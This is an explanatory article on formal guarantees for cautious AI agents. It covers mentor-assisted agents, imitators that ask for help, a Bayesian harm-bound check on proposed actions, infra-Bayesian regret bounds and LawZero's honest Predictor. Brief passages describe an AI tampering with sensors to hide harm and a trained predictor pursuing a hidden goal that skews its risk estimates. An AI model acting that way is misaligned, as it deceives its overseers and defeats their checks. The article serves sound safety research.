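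Nobody has to define $E$ or be able to recognise it, as long as it is simple enough for one of the agent's hypotheses to detect. But the agent may have to be extremely cautious. If $w(\mu)$ is 1% and $c_E$ is 1/1,000, a 99% guarantee requires $\beta = 0.9999999$. Letting the mentor choose every action at first could help, because it would usually raise the probability of the true environment before the agent takes over.

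The guarantee also stops applying to an event once it has happened. If the mentor causes one small chemical leak, the theorem no longer rules out the agent causing small leaks.

### An imitator that asks for help

In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) apply similar caution to an agent that copies a human demonstrator. The agent has hypotheses about what the demonstrator would do, and it takes each action with the lowest probability that any of its leading hypotheses assigns to that action. With the remaining probability, it asks the demonstrator.

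For example, suppose one leading hypothesis is that the demonstrator brakes 70% of the time and swerves 30%, and another is that each happens half the time. The imitator then brakes with probability 50%, swerves with probability 30%, and asks for help with the remaining 20%. The probability of asking would be zero if the leading hypotheses agreed.

The main assumption is again that the true hypothesis is among those considered. If it has prior $w$ and the cutoff for a "leading" hypothesis is $\alpha$, it stays among the leading hypotheses forever with probability at least $1 - \alpha/w$. The imitator's behaviour then approaches the demonstrator's, and the imitator asks for help less and less often. Earlier theory covered only environments that restart, where mistakes have no lasting effect.

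Cohen and colleagues tested the imitator on a simulated travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. A client quits if the recommendations clearly stop matching their tastes. The imitator started with about half a million hypotheses and asked for help about 487 times in 32,768 steps. No client quit in any of the 20 runs.

The proved bounds are far weaker than this. With the test's settings, the theorem on asking for help limits the sum of the cubed probabilities of asking to about $10^{50}$, but that sum can't exceed 32,768 anyway. Another theorem shows that events that are very unlikely under the demonstrator stay unlikely under the imitator. With 1,000 steps, two possible actions, $w = 1/2$ and $\alpha = 0.01$, its bound on the probability of a bad event falls below 100% only if the demonstrator's probability of causing that event is below about $10^{-21{,}000}$. The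 paper calls the dependence on $w$ a weakness and leaves open whether a better rate is possible.

### Deriving a bound on the probability of harm

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) uses cautious hypotheses to check another AI system's actions. The paper compares the hypotheses to a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the data. One member is right, but nobody knows which. A majority vote could overrule that member, but the highest probability of harm that any member predicts is always at least as high as the right member's prediction.

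In the formal version, each theory $\tau_i$ has a prior $P(i)$, and the true theory $\tau_{i^*}$ has a prior above zero. After $t$ observations, the check keeps a set $I_\alpha$. A theory is in this set if its posterior is at least $\alpha$ times the combined posterior of itself and all the more probable theories. If $\alpha < \delta P(i^*)$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\Pr(\text{harm} \mid x, \tau_{i^*}) \;\le\; \max_{i \in I_\alpha} \Pr(\text{harm} \mid x, \tau_i)$$

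for every proposed action $x$ at every time. Both sides also depend on the observations so far.

To derive this, let $p_t$ be the posterior of the true theory and let $W_t = 1/p_t$. Let $q(z)$ be the probability that the true theory gives to the next observation $z$, and let $m(z)$ be the average of this probability over all theories, weighted by their posteriors. By Bayes' rule $p_{t+1} = p_t\, q(z)/m(z)$, and therefore $W_{t+1} = W_t\, m(z)/q(z)$. The observation really is drawn from $q$, so the expected value of $W_{t+1}$ is

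$$\sum_{z:\,q(z)>0} q(z)\, W_t\, \frac{m(z)}{q(z)} \;=\; W_t \sum_{z:\,q(z)>0} m(z) \;\le\; W_t.$$

If $W_t$ were a share price, nobody could expect to profit from holding the share. But if the price had more than a $\delta$ chance of ever reaching $W_0/\delta$, someone could profit on average by buying at $W_0$ and selling at $W_0/\delta$. So with probability at least $1-\delta$, $W_t$ stays below $W_0/\delta$ forever, which means that $p_t$ stays above $\delta P(i^*)$ and therefore above $\alpha$. The combined posterior in the membership test is never more than 1, so a theory with a posterior above $\alpha$ always passes. The true theory is then always in the set, and the highest prediction in the set is at least the true probability of harm.

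The bound is also relevant to sensor tampering, which ARC illustrates with the example of the diamond and the camera. Suppose that a variable means "harm occurred" under one theory and "the sensors recorded harm" under another. The theories make the same predictions until the sensors fail, so a small enough $\alpha$ keeps both. If tampering counts as harm under the first theory, the check can block the first attempt to tamper. But after a successful attempt, the data would favour the wrong theory.

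### When caution prevents useful action

Bengio and colleagues tested the check on a game in which an agent chooses one of ten options each round, for up to 25 rounds. The agent learns the average rewards by playing, but a reward above a certain level causes an explosion and ends the game. The check rejects any option whose estimated risk exceeds a limit.

With a small $\alpha$, the check rejected almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. With intermediate values, it performed much like a simpler check that averages the risk over all theories, and was sometimes worse on both safety and reward. Even a check that used the true risks did badly with a limit of 10% per round, because 25 rounds at that risk give a 93% chance of an explosion.

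Some hypothesis can nearly always connect a harmless action to a disaster, as with the broad world models of formal proof. Bengio and colleagues list the resulting excessive caution as an open problem and suggest using a mentor. Cohen and Hutter's agent eventually stops needing its mentor, but they give no bound on how long this takes. A mentor is also least useful on tasks that nobody yet knows how to do safely, which is where people most want an advanced AI system.

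### Regret, traps and infra-Bayesianism

In her learning-theoretic programme, Vanessa Kosoy looks for guarantees on how quickly an agent learns. These are usually bounds on regret, the difference between the reward the best policy would earn and the reward the agent earns. If each round is worth at most 1 and regret grows as $\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ rounds, the agent earns about 100 less than the best policy over 10,000 rounds, or 1% of the maximum reward, and about 1,000 less over a million rounds, or 0.1%.

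Traps, which are mistakes an agent can't recover from, make such bounds impossible in general. Suppose an agent must enter one of two identical doors, and one of them locks behind it forever and leaves it with no reward. However the agent chooses, it has at least a 50% chance of entering the wrong door in at least one version of this world. Its expected regret in that version grows in proportion to $T$. But according to Cohen and Hutter, Kosoy proved a regret bound in 2019 for an agent with an expert mentor and a finite set of models that includes the true one.

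Realizability is the condition that the truth is among the agent's models. It is implausible in the real world, because the world contains the agent itself and other systems at least as complex. If realizability fails, a Bayesian agent can become confident in a false model, as Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) explain in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*.

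Infra-Bayesianism relaxes realizability by letting a hypothesis be a whole set $\Psi$ of probability distributions. The agent doesn't assign probabilities to the members of the set. It values each plan by the worst case,

$$\mathbb{E}_\Psi[f] = \min_{\mu \in \Psi} \mathbb{E}_\mu[f],$$

where $f$ is the reward from the plan.

Suppose a delivery robot can use a corridor or a street. Its hypothesis is that the corridor is clear at least 70% of the time and the street exactly 60%. The robot chooses the corridor, which guarantees an average success rate of at least 70%. It doesn't need to model who uses the corridor or why. The hypothesis can stay true even if people change their habits every day or react to the robot.

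Worst-case planning also needs a new rule for learning from observations. Suppose distributions A and B are both possible, and under each, a light turns red or green with equal probability. The agent has a choice only if the light is red.

| | Under A | Under B | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward after green | 1 | 0 | |
| Reward for X after red | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Reward for Y after red | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
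| Average for the plan "X if red" | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Average for the plan "Y if red" | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Before the light changes, the best plan is to choose X if it turns red. If the agent discarded the green case on seeing red, it would compare 0.3 for X with 0.5 for Y and switch to Y. The infra-Bayesian rule keeps the green case as a constant, here 0.5 for A and 0 for B, so the agent still compares 0.40 for X with 0.25 for Y and chooses X.

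Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first proof-of-concept agent of this kind. They report that it had lower worst-case regret than classical agents, but it handles only simple decision problems in which the environment has no changing state.

### The 2025 regret bounds

Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, prove bounds for hypotheses of this type. A model $M$ gives each action $a$ a set of distributions. In every round the environment can use any distribution in the set, and its choice may depend on what the agent did before. If $f^M(a)$ is the worst-case average reward for $a$, the regret after $T$ rounds is

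$$\max_{\theta \text{ consistent with } M}\Big(T \max_a f^M(a) - \mathbb{E}_\theta[\text{total reward}]\Big).$$

For the robot, this means comparing its successes in 1,000 trips with a target of 700. Several models can be true at once. An agent with low regret on all its models does about as well as the best guarantee among the true ones.

The learner combines its models in a kind of prediction market. Each model has a bettor, and the learner sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth never changes. If the odds stayed far from a true model's predictions for long, its bettor would eventually win more than all the money in the market, which is impossible, so the total error is limited. Another bettor profits when the market predicts more reward than the agent receives, which keeps the learner from overestimating its reward. With a million models and 99% confidence, the total error is at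 most about 19, where each round contributes at most 1.

For tasks with $S$ states, $A$ actions and $H$ steps per episode, the regret after $T$ episodes is at most about $H\sqrt{S^3 A T}$, apart from logarithmic factors. The best previous bound grew faster with the number of episodes, as $T^{2/3}$, but more slowly with the number of states. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the new bound becomes lower after about $S^7 A$ episodes, or 40 million for 10 states and 4 actions. For robust linear bandits, another class of problems, the bound now grows in proportion to the dimension of the model class instead of its square.

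Appel and Kosoy's algorithm is not computationally efficient, and they don't know whether an efficient one can achieve regret that grows as $\sqrt{T}$ for these tasks. The result also doesn't address permanent traps. Every episode starts again from the same state, so an irreversible mistake can ruin only one episode, but there would be no reset after a real catastrophe.

### How far can realizability be relaxed?

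Cohen and Hutter answer the realizability objection by having the agent consider every environment that a computer program could simulate. This makes the assumption almost harmless, but nobody could compute the resulting posterior. Cohen and colleagues accept that a model of a demonstrator will never match the real person exactly. They think a close enough model would plausibly be enough, but they haven't proved it.

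Infra-Bayesianism is a better answer in principle, since the agent's description of its environment can be partial as long as it is true. But a true description may be too weak to be useful. "Anything can happen", for example, is always true but guarantees nothing. A stronger description, such as "the corridor is clear at least 70% of the time", is useful but becomes false if the building closes. To guarantee that an action won't cause a catastrophe, the agent needs a true description that rules out catastrophe even in unusual circumstances. Finding such a description may be as hard as writing the verified world models that formal proof requires.

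### LawZero's attempt to train a cautious predictor

A trained network may not run the algorithms in these theorems. LawZero, an AI safety organisation founded by Yoshua Bengio, wants to train a network to approximate the Bayesian calculation. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) presents its plan for a "Scientist AI" that explains the world without pursuing goals. According to *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), the long-term plan is to train the system from scratch, possibly with GFlowNets, a method for sampling and weighting candidate theories. Developers could use it for research or as a check on AI agents.

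Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) develop the plan in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Their Predictor estimates the probability that a statement is true. Its training data separates established facts from claims, so a false statement on a website appears only as "this website claimed that...". The Predictor has to estimate whether the claim is true instead of learning to repeat it. Training never rewards a prediction for its effects on the world, which removes one incentive to manipulate people. A separate check withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the predicted probability of harm too much.

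This check is less cautious than the 2024 bound because it averages over theories. In the boiler example, the average probability that high heat causes a burst is 18%, while the probability under the most pessimistic theory is 100%. Developers could compensate with a stricter limit.

The main safety result is

$$\Pr(\text{training produces a dangerous Predictor}) \le C \times R.$$

Here $R$ is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among randomly initialised ones with about the same loss, and $C$ is the largest factor by which training can multiply this share. For example, if $R$ is $10^{-12}$ and $C$ is 1,000, the risk is at most one in a billion. Bengio and colleagues argue that $R$ is tiny because serious harm would require the Predictor to underestimate risk in a coordinated way across many questions. They expect $C$ to be small because training never rewards harm.

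The argument for $C$ is the weaker of the two. Random networks rarely make coordinated errors, but gradient descent finds structured networks, and a single hidden goal could cause all the errors at once. Bengio and colleagues reply that such a goal would either increase the loss or show up in the system's ordinary-language explanations. But errors on questions that training never samples wouldn't affect the measured loss. They also accept that a network might hold beliefs it can't express in words, so they have only partly solved the problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

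The guarantee is relative to the ideal Bayesian posterior, so it doesn't cover dangers that the data doesn't reveal. It also excludes honest mistakes, misuse, adversarial questions and the safety of agents built on the Predictor. The design assumes realizability, which Bengio and colleagues defend by allowing models written as programs of any length. They specify what the system for separating facts from claims must do but give no complete algorithm for it. The Predictor would not start from an existing language model, although they suggest that fine-tuning one with their method could provide early evidence about whether the method improves safety and accuracy.
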